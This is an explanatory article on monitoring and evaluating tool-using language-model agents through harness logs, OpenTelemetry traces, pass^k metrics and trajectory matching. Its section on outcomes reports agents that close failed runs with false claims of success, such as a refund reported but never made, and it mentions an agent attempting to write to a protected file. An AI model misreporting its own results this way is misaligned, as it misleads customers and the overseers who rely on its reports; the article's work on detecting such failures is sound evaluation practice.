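# Monitoring the tool use of language-model agents: logs, trajectory metrics and written reflection as evaluation signals

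## How tool-using agents work and how their runs are evaluated

A language-model agent is a program that connects a large language model to a set of tools and lets the model choose which tool to use at each step until it stops. The tools are software functions that do things like search the web, query a database, make a payment or send an email. Each tool call passes through software that can record it. People who build or supervise agents read these records to find out whether the agent did its job, how it did it, and whether it still works as it did last month.

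In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start with ReAct, a prompting method from 2022–23 in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. They write that evaluation has changed along with the agents. Early benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) checked whether a function call had valid syntax and arguments. Later ones check whether the agent finishes a whole task in an environment that responds to it.

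### The agent loop

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with four tools: `get_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Order O-17 arrived late, and the agent has to refund the customer the amount that the shop's current policy sets. The model can do none of this by itself, since all it produces is text. A surrounding program, the harness, does the acting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

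1. The harness sends the model its context: the instructions, the customer's message, and a description of each tool with the arguments it accepts.
2. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named function. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives its parts as an identifier, the tool's name and an input, here `get_order` and the number O-17.
3. The harness runs the function and captures the result. The model never receives the function's code, only its description and what it returns.
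4. The harness adds the call and the result to the context and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 for as long as the model's responses contain tool calls for the harness to run. It ends when a response stops for some other reason, such as a final answer, a length limit or a refusal.

When a tool call fails, the harness returns the error message as the result, flagged as an error, and the loop continues, so the model can try something else. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's servers. The developer's harness does not execute those calls, so it has to take its record of them from the response.

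Each result is added to the context for the next step, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. For example, an agent that reads the wrong policy at its second call will compute the wrong refund even if it applies that policy correctly.

### Runs, trajectories, outcomes and graders

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a trial. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning during the run. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends.

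Two formal definitions help distinguish a run's trajectory from its outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines a trajectory as one long text, C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening prompt, each G is something the model generated, each R is the environment's response, and ⊕ joins them end to end. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as alternating states and actions, (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), with a function f that gives 1 if the run completed the task and 0 if it failed. The first definition includes only text that the model produced or received, so it omits a database row that no call reads back, even though that row may determine whether the customer got the money.

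The agent's closing message is part of the trajectory and does not establish the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success in runs that failed, using 9,876 published runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one run, the agent reported a refund of $686 that was not in the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, about 6% of all runs. Such runs made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. The lower telecom rate suggests that independent checking helps prevent these failures, though Advani treats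 this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 cases. False claims were identified by word patterns in the closing message, and these labels agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

A *grader* is anything that scores some aspect of a run. It may be code, a person, or a model judge (a language model that grades), and it may look at the trajectory, the outcome or both. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, uses code as its grader. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task so that only one final database could be right. Their grader checks whether the database at the end of the run matches the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, then multiplies the two results, each 0 or 1. This method is fast and doesn't depend on opinion, but it relies on the task's author having foreseen every good solution. Anthropic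 reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task on τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which runs the loop, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the runs and applies the graders. Here, "harness" alone means the agent harness. A score depends on both the model and its harness, so it matters which harness a test used. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the open-weight model Devstral-2 solved on average 63.5% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another.

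### Why identical inputs give different runs

An agent given the same task twice will usually produce two different trajectories. The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one.

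Setting the temperature to 0 ought to make a model's output repeatable, but on most servers it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The lab requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

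With arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but one test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source serving program. Anyone who controls the server can therefore remove this source of variation, but the environment can still vary between runs. Search results change, tools time out, and in τ-bench a second language model simulates the customer and words its requests differently each time.

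In an agent, these small differences carry into later steps through the loop. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses, with ten runs of each configuration. The benchmark's 500 tasks require fixes to real faults in open-source software, and the projects' own tests grade the fixes. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Even at temperature 0, one model's two attempts at a fault in Django, a web framework, matched for 93 tokens before diverging on "Let me search" versus "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded. This pair doesn't prove that the wording decided the result, since later random differences could also have affected it. Across the full benchmark,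 a configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was used.

### pass@k and pass^k

If a single run is a draw from a range of possible runs, a success rate needs a number of attempts attached to it. Two measures do this. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p,

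pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in all three runs (pass^3) is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds in at least one of them (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The two measures are equal for a single run, and the gap between them widens as the number of runs grows.

Evaluators estimate p from repeated runs. Cubing the observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an unlucky one lowers it. Yao and colleagues instead estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. For six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%.

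Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and pass^3 can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. An average of 75% implies a pass^3 of 42% only if every task has that same rate. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75%. Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one harness. If every task were equally hard for it, its pass^5 would be about 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%.

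*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on performance under repetition and pass^k as a lower bound. It argues that even pass^k, as an aggregate, can conceal a decline on one task when another improves. The choice between the two metrics depends on the consequences of a failure. Pass@k can suit a programming agent whose attempts run against tests before anyone uses them, since one success in five may be enough. Pass^k is a better fit for an agent that issues refunds, because a wrong amount has already left the account before a second attempt begins.

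In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight attempts. By spring 2026 the strongest text-based agents were passing about 85% of τ-bench's tasks on a single attempt, according to *τ-voice*, a paper from Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark. Consistency has risen more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly compared with accuracy. They measure separately whether an agent's repeated runs end the same way and whether those runs take similar actions in a similar order.

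### Two runs of the refund task

Under the shop's current policy, the customer with the late order O-17 should get a refund of 26. As a safeguard, the refund tool itself rejects any amount above 30. A reference trajectory, a correct sequence of calls written in advance, has four calls. The agent makes two attempts, runs A and B.

| Call | Reference | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order(O-17)` | `get_order(O-17)` | `get_order(O-17)` |
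| 2 | `get_policy(current)` | `get_order(O-17)` | `get_policy(outdated)` |
| 3 | `issue_refund(26)` | `issue_refund(40)`: error | `issue_refund(20)` |
| 4 | `send_email(26)` | `get_policy(current)` | `send_email(20)` |
| 5 | | `issue_refund(26)` | |
| 6 | | `send_email(26)` | |

Run A looks up the same order twice and tries to pay out 40 before reading any policy. The tool rejects the payment, the agent then reads the current policy, and the customer receives the correct amount, 26, and an email stating it. Run B is as short as the reference and all its calls execute, but it fails on outcome because the customer receives 20. A supervisor who checked only for errors and wasted calls would send A for review and approve B.

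Untidy successes like A are easy to find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent that took 13 actions to complete a shopping task that can be done in 9, after it ran two product names together in the search box and got no results. The task still counted as passed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) criticizes the same problem in the scoring of conversations, where a success after 20 turns scores the same as one after 3.

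The attempted refund of 40 is more serious than the repeated lookup, because only the tool's limit stopped it. *Beyond Task Completion* uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state but breaks a mandatory rule. The evaluator has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as breaking a rule. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores goal, process and evidence separately, and in a similar case it counts the attempt as a violation. A code repair that passes all its tests gets full marks for the goal but none for process if the agent earlier tried to write to a protected file.

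An outcome check misses more when more rules govern how a task must be done. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, two agents file identical disputes over an unauthorised payment, but only one gives the customer a notice that US banking rules require in that case. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right final state, but only 13.8% of all runs did so and met every process requirement. The gap is partly due to strict marking, since one failed item fails the whole process check. The researchers also turned the regulations into test criteria themselves. But even under a much more lenient standard, many runs would reach the right final state without following the rules well enough to satisfy a compliance officer.

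Run B has the opposite problem, and a loose outcome check would miss it too. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative set of graders for a refund task, which checks among other things that the refund's status is "processed", that the amount is at most 100, and that the reply is based on the policy the agent retrieved. Run B would pass all three checks. Its email also matches the database, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The tool's limit doesn't catch it either, because it only blocks refunds that are too large. Yao and colleagues similarly designed τ-bench so that the tools enforce only some of the rules. One tool rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the baggage allowance itself. To catch run B, a grader must compare the refund with the correct amount, 26. That check would show the shop that the refund is wrong, but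 to find out why, the shop would have to look at the path, where the error is in the argument of the second call.

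## What a tool-call log records and what can be measured from it

In run B, the agent asked for the outdated policy and then refunded 20 instead of 26. The shop can trace the wrong refund to that request only if its harness stored the arguments of each call. Tools that follow the OpenTelemetry standard, described below, leave arguments out by default. A log without arguments still provides call counts, error rates and running times, but the shop couldn't use it to find out why the customer received 20.

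### One log record, field by field

The table shows a record of run B's second call, with invented values. The right-hand column gives the matching name in OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does while it runs.

| Field | Value | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | `run-B` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` or a custom field |
| Record ID and parent ID | `b-05`, under `b-01` | span ID, parent span ID |
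| Tool call ID | `call_02` | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Tool name | `get_policy` | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Tool version | 3 | custom field |
| Arguments | `version: outdated` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Raw result | "Late delivery: refund 20" | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Error status | none | `error.type` |
| Start and end | 10:04:07.12, 10:04:07.30 | span start and end |
| Tokens | 2,500 in, 40 out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
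| Model version | exact model name | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Prompt version | `support-12` | custom field |

The fields in the last three rows describe the model call that produced the request, so a log usually keeps them in a separate record. The tool call ID matches each request to its result, which matters when a model requests several calls at once. The parent ID records which operation started which, since this can't be determined from timestamps alone when calls run in parallel.

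Version fields are easy to forget, and the OpenTelemetry record of a tool call has a field for the tool's description but none for its version. If a developer changes `get_policy` to return last year's policy unless the agent asks for the current one, the tool's name stays the same, and without a version number the agent appears to have got worse on its own. The description needs a version too, since the model reads it before choosing a tool. For the model itself, OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the name the developer requested and the name of the model that answered.

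The raw result can differ from what the model received, because harnesses shorten long results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default, according to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*. If a harness cuts off the end of a policy, the log should hold both the full text and the shortened version. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell an agent that ignored a rule from one that never received it.

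Error status doesn't capture every failed call. A function that returns the text "order not found" has technically run without an error. To catch such failures, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched the returned text for markers such as "not found", "invalid" and "denied". This catches more failed calls, but it could also flag a policy document that contains the word "invalid".

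Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that providers define "input tokens" differently. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and the provider reads 9,000 of them from a cache of earlier requests, OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens. Anthropic would report 1,000 in its main input field and the cached tokens in a separate field. A developer who compares only those two figures will underestimate the cost of the Anthropic call.

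### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

A *span* is the record of one timed operation. It has a name, a start, an end, a set of fields and usually a parent. A *trace* is a set of spans with the same trace ID, which the parent IDs arrange into a tree. Run B would look like this, where each `chat` span is one request to the model:

```
b-01  invoke_agent support
  b-02  chat
  b-03  execute_tool get_order
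  b-04  chat
  b-05  execute_tool get_policy
  b-06  chat
  b-07  execute_tool issue_refund
  b-08  chat
  b-09  execute_tool send_email
  b-10  chat
```

One run may produce several traces. Anthropic's agents for Office programs, for example, produce a new trace for each user turn, according to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*. A run ID or conversation ID is then needed to link the traces.

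OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for spans and fields so that monitoring products from different vendors can read the same trace. The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Holloran found on 4 December that everything there still had the status "Development", which means that names can change.

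Some field names have already changed. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in each release, including the replacement of `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. The field for tokens written to a cache was `cache_creation` in an earlier copy of the conventions and is `cache_write` in Holloran's December code. A chart that adds up the old field will fall to zero after an upgrade, and a supervisor could easily mistake that for a change in the agent. Recording which version of the conventions each trace uses helps avoid this mistake.

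Model providers have nonetheless begun to build on the conventions. On 14 October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports traces to customers' monitoring products from Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts), the Messages API (through which developers send requests to Claude) and the company's software development kits. The traces record the latency, token counts and identifiers of each agent turn, model call and tool use. The kits export traces automatically, but for the other two sources the customer has to set a destination in Anthropic's console. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reported that Anthropic added Databricks MLflow as a destination in early November.

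The shop needs its own log even if the provider exports one. When a developer uses the Messages API, the developer's harness runs functions such as `issue_refund`, and the provider can't see what happens inside them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write their own spans for any tool calls that automatic recording misses.

### Why the harness should write the log

The harness should write the log because it runs the calls and so has their exact arguments and results. A log kept by the agent would be more text from the model, no more reliable than its closing message. For the same reason, the agent's tools should not be able to edit the harness's log. The agent's written reasons can be a useful addition to that log, but they can't replace it.

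Harness logs can be wrong too. An early version of the software that Naagarajan and Streif used to read their agent's output recognized only one of two formats for tool calls, and it labelled every tool call as a reply to the user. They fixed it, reprocessed all the runs and checked 654 tool results against the environment's own logs. A timeout can also leave a log that doesn't match what happened. If a shop's agent requests a refund and no answer comes back, the harness records an error, but the payment company may have paid the refund anyway. Only the payment records can show whether it did.

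Replaying a run requires a more detailed log than counting its tool calls does. The kind of replay that takes the least compute doesn't run the model. Instead, software restores the database to its state before the run and reapplies the recorded changes one at a time. This needs a snapshot of the starting state and the exact arguments of every call that changed the database.

To let the agent continue from the middle of a run, the harness must also have stored everything the model had received up to that point, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, and each message and result in its original form. It also needs the model version, the sampling settings and, if the tools read live data, the state of that data at the chosen step. A trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings supports neither kind of replay because it omits arguments, results and messages.

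### Simple counts and their likely causes

Besides accuracy, Anthropic advises developers to collect the running time of each call and task and the number of tool calls, tokens and tool errors. Developers can measure these, and count duplicate calls, without a reference answer or a second model.

| Count | How to compute it | What a high value may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per run | tool calls in one run | a hard task, tools that each do too little, an agent that is stuck |
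| Error rate per tool | failed calls ÷ all calls to that tool | an unclear description of the arguments, an outage, a skipped step |
| Duplicate calls | calls with the same tool and arguments as an earlier call in the run | results that arrive in pieces that are too small, an agent that ignores what it has |
| Latency | end time minus start time | a slow service, retries, very large results |
| Tokens per run | input and output tokens, summed over model calls | long results, long runs, unneeded tool descriptions |

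On calls, errors and duplicates, run B looks better than run A, even though it underpaid the customer.

The same count can also have different causes. Anthropic treats many invalid-argument errors as a sign that a tool may need a clearer description or better examples. In run A, though, the refund of 40 failed because the agent had not yet read the policy, and the description may have been fine. A reviewer has to look at which calls came before the error to tell the two cases apart. Duplicates are also ambiguous. A second `get_order` straight after the first adds nothing, but a second one after `issue_refund` may be a sensible check that the payment went through. A better rule counts a repeat only when nothing has changed the data in between.

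Measured latency depends on where the span begins and ends. If the software retries a refused request outside the span, the measurement excludes the wait. Holloran therefore recommends one span around the whole operation, including retries. An average also obscures occasional long waits, so developers usually track the median and a high percentile such as the 95th.

Input tokens grow faster than tool calls because the harness resends the whole context at every step. Suppose the first request has 2,000 tokens and each tool call adds 500. Run B, with four tool calls, makes five model calls of 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500 and 4,000 input tokens, or 15,000 in all. Run A, with six tool calls, makes seven model calls and uses 24,500 input tokens. Run A has 50% more tool calls than run B but uses 63% more input tokens.

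Some faults leave all of these counts normal. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results and made the answers worse. Such a search runs without an error and takes no longer than any other. Anthropic found the habit while analysing tool calls and corrected it by improving the tool's description. A log that left out the arguments of each call would not have contained the evidence. Once such a habit is known, it is easy to count, for instance as the share of queries that contain a year the user never mentioned.

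### How well these signals reveal silent failures

A *silent failure* is a run that misses its goal without any error or crash, as run B does. Naagarajan and Streif measured how well various signals identify such runs, and their paper also covers methods for locating the failing step. Their agent, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, worked on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks while another model played the customer. The agent succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human without completing the task.

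They scored each signal by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. With 596 failures and 64 successes, there are 38,144 pairs to compare. A value of 1 means the signal ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and a value below 0.5 means the signal tends to give successful runs the higher suspicion scores.

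| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The first two signals require only counting. Transcript length predicts failure fairly well on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up. In retail, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a rule that flags long runs does slightly worse than chance. Across eleven test sets, including arithmetic and finance questions, the AUROC of transcript length ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. A team that wants to use length has to check whether longer or shorter runs are more likely to fail on each kind of task.

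To measure text similarity, software converts the agent's messages into a list of numbers and calculates its distance from the average of known successful runs. This signal's score depended heavily on which model simulated the customer. On smaller sets of runs with the same agent, it scored 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with an open-weight model. A good result with one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how the signal would perform with real customers.

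The strongest signal comes from inside the model. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif read them from the last layer just before each action, which gives a list hₜ of d = 4,096 numbers at step t. Using successful runs only, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number, and scored each step by its distance from normal:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

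A run's score is the largest zₜ among its steps. The method needs enough runs known to have succeeded and a new reference whenever the agent changes, but no examples of failure.

Activations clearly outperformed transcript length and text similarity in this test. Their advantage over counting steps is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for steps). Part of the activation score also comes from length, and the score falls to 0.679 after a statistical correction for it. Many developers can't use activations because a company that uses a model through a provider's interface normally receives only text and token counts.

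Tool errors scored 0.684, but on a separate set of 165 runs with 21 successes, so that figure shouldn't be ranked with the others. Duplicates and loops were little help. A score based on repeated calls and repeated switches between the same tools was above zero in only 27.2% of failing runs, compared with 14.1% of successful ones, as expected for an agent that stops early. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error from a pool of their runs, activations scored 0.624 on the rest, and text similarity was indistinguishable from guessing. These are probably the fairest estimates for a failure like run B, where nothing in the log looks wrong.

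These numbers come from a weak agent that mostly failed by giving up. A stronger agent will more often finish the task but get a detail wrong, and there is less evidence on that kind of failure. On arithmetic problems, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, activations scored 0.733 for one model and 0.63 for another. Text similarity scored slightly higher for the second model, but the difference could be due to chance.

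Alerts also become less reliable when failures are rare. *Precision* is the share of alerts that turn out to be failures. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of good runs, Naagarajan and Streif report a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. Both figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. If a shop has 10,000 runs and 100 of them fail, the detector will flag about 63 failures and 990 good runs, so staff would open about 17 flagged runs for each failure they find. They would open about 100 if they picked runs at random, so the detector is still useful for deciding what to review first, but it would be a poor basis for blocking refunds automatically.

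### Redaction, sampling, retention and legal duties

The fields that explain a failure are also the ones most likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that both arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and advises that instrumentation leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless a developer opts in. For testing, it suggests recording the content directly on the spans. For production systems with sensitive or high-volume data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. One practical reason, according to Holloran, is that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

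Crude redaction can destroy evidence. If the harness replaces every amount with "[number]", a refund of 20 looks the same as a refund of 26. If it blanks out order numbers, nobody can count duplicates. Replacing each order number with a keyed code, so that O-17 always becomes the same meaningless string, keeps duplicates countable. The key must be secret because order numbers are short enough for an outsider to guess and test one by one.

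Sampling means keeping only some of the traces to save money. Software can choose at the start of a run, when little more than the model and provider names is available, or at the end, when it can keep every run with an error. Keeping only the runs with errors would discard run B, so a shop that looks for silent failures also needs a random sample of runs without errors. It needs those runs whole, because a partial run can't be scored. The sample also has to be large enough to be likely to include failures. If 1% of runs fail and the shop keeps 100 at random, the chance that it has kept no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

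How long to keep a log depends partly on how long failures take to come to light. A customer may dispute a refund months later, for example. But EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires, and people can ask to see their data or have it deleted. Anthropic lets business customers send traces from its Office agents to their own collector, which gives them control over retention and encryption. Naagarajan and Streif add that alerts should be part of the audit trail, because an operator could otherwise use a detector that costs little to run to find failing runs and quietly drop them.

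Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists the fields to record only for some biometric systems. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness would generally count as high-risk, but one that refunds late orders normally would not.

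The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for uses of that second kind and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company with a high-risk system should take its deadline from the Act's current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

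## Comparing a run with a reference sequence of tool calls

If a log records the arguments of each call, software can compare a run with a reference trajectory call by call. For the refund task, the reference is `get_order(O-17)`, `get_policy(current)`, `issue_refund(26)` and `send_email(26)`. The comparison takes little compute and gives the same score every time, but the score depends heavily on what counts as a match.

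### Six metrics and the two refund runs

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, a guide to the company's evaluation service, defines six metrics for trajectories:

- *Exact match* is 1 if the run consists of the reference calls in the same order and nothing else. Otherwise it is 0.
- *In-order match* is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in the reference order, even with other calls in between.
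- *Any-order match* is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in any order, again with extra calls allowed.
- *Precision* is the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference calls that also appear in the run.
- *Single-tool use* is 1 if the run uses one named tool at least once. It needs no reference.

In run A, the agent looked up the order twice and tried to refund 40 before it read the policy and refunded the correct 26. In run B, the agent read the outdated policy and refunded 20.

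| Metric | Run A | Run B, arguments compared | Run B, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 5/6 or 4/6 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| Recall | 4/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| Single-tool use (`get_policy`) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Run A passes the in-order match because that metric ignores everything between the reference calls. It treats the attempted refund of 40 the same as a harmless repeat. Any-order match is looser and would also pass an agent that paid 26 before reading the policy.

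Run A has two values for precision because there are two ways to count the duplicate `get_order` call. Google's definition counts every call in the run that appears in the reference, so both `get_order` calls count and precision is 5/6. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library that pairs each reference call with at most one call in the run, which gives 4/6. Only the second method treats the duplicate as an error, and it gives it the same weight as the attempted overpayment.

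The counting rule can also affect recall. Suppose the reference requires `get_order` twice, once at the start and once after the refund to confirm it. Taken literally, Google's definition would give full recall to an agent that called `get_order` only once.

When arguments are compared, run B scores 1/4 on both precision and recall. This counts the wrong policy, the wrong refund and the wrong email as three separate mistakes, although the last two followed from the first. When only names are compared, run B gets a perfect score on every metric and looks better than run A. Google's sample data contain a similar case, in which the agent turned off `device_3` instead of `device_2`.

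All-or-nothing scores also don't show how close a failed run came to the reference. Arora and colleagues tested two open-weight models on 100 questions that each required several independent calls. The smaller model got every call right on 80 questions, and its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged 0.905 over all 100. Its F1 on the 20 questions it failed therefore averaged about 0.5.

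### When two calls count as the same

The strictest rule requires identical arguments. It rejects the text "26" where the reference has the number 26, even if the tool accepts both. A type-aware comparison first converts each value to its proper type, such as a number or a date. It may also allow for rounding. Anthropic describes a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991….

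Another approach is to list the acceptable values for each argument, as in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calls. Arora and colleagues allow such lists and also a "subset" mode, in which a call matches if it contains every argument in the reference, even if it contains others. Subset mode works well for optional settings but can be dangerous for payments. If the reference gives only the amount, it would accept a refund of 26 sent to the wrong account.

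Looser rules make it harder to pair calls. Suppose the reference contains `search(shoes)` and `search(shoes, size 42)`, and the agent makes the same two calls in the opposite order. In subset mode, the agent's more specific search matches both reference calls. A program that pairs calls greedily might assign it to `search(shoes)`, leaving the agent's other search unmatched. Arora and colleagues avoid this by computing a maximum bipartite matching, the one-to-one pairing with the most matches. They found greedy pairing in three other evaluation tools, including BFCL's own.

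Free text, such as an email to the customer, has to be compared by meaning because two agents will rarely word it the same way. Software can measure the similarity of the texts, or a model judge can decide whether they convey the same thing. Two emails that differ only in the amount promised, 20 or 26, are nearly identical, so the amount still needs an exact check. A judge can also compare whole trajectories. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge's prompt includes a reference trajectory "as a reference solution, not as the only valid solution". The judge has to give a score from 0 to 10 and separate verdicts on the choice of tools, their order and the use of their results. This gives the agent more freedom, but the score then depends on the judge's accuracy.

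All these rules test whether a call matches the reference. A separate check, which needs no reference, tests whether the call is valid for its tool.

### References that allow more than one path

The refund reference puts `get_order` before `get_policy`. An agent that read the policy first would fail the in-order match, even though neither call depends on the other's result. A *partial order* avoids this by specifying only the necessary orderings. Here, both lookups must come before the refund, and the refund before the email. *TRAJECT-Bench*, a benchmark from He, Dai and colleagues (2025), uses a simple version of this idea, storing independent calls as unordered sets and dependent calls as ordered chains.

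A partial order can be stricter or looser than an in-order match. If the rule is that *every* `issue_refund` must come after `get_policy`, run A fails because it tried to pay 40 before calling `get_policy`. Run A passes the in-order match, which only checks that a correct sequence exists somewhere in the run.

Some tasks have several solutions, all of which the evaluator can list. Arora and colleagues' library scores a run against the listed solution that fits it best. They call this score optimistic because the library chooses the solution based on the run itself.

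*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds references for programming tasks by merging at least five passing runs of each task. Steps the runs share form a single path, which branches where the runs differ. Equivalent actions, such as searching for the same text with two different commands, count as the same step. No run is scored against a reference that includes it.

A reference merged from only a few runs may penalise valid strategies that none of them used, while merging many runs makes it permissive. In a pilot, the score's AUROC for separating passing from failing runs was 0.749 with two merged runs and 0.777 with five. In the main test, a simpler method that compared each run with every known passing run and kept the best match did slightly better than the merged reference, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.766. Sahoo and colleagues still prefer the merged reference because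 it shows where a run diverged from the known solutions.

### TRAJECT-Bench and the stages of a missed call

Recall doesn't show why a reference call is missing. The agent may have failed to find the tool, found it but not used it, or used it with the wrong arguments. A 2026 study uses a revised version of TRAJECT-Bench to separate these cases.

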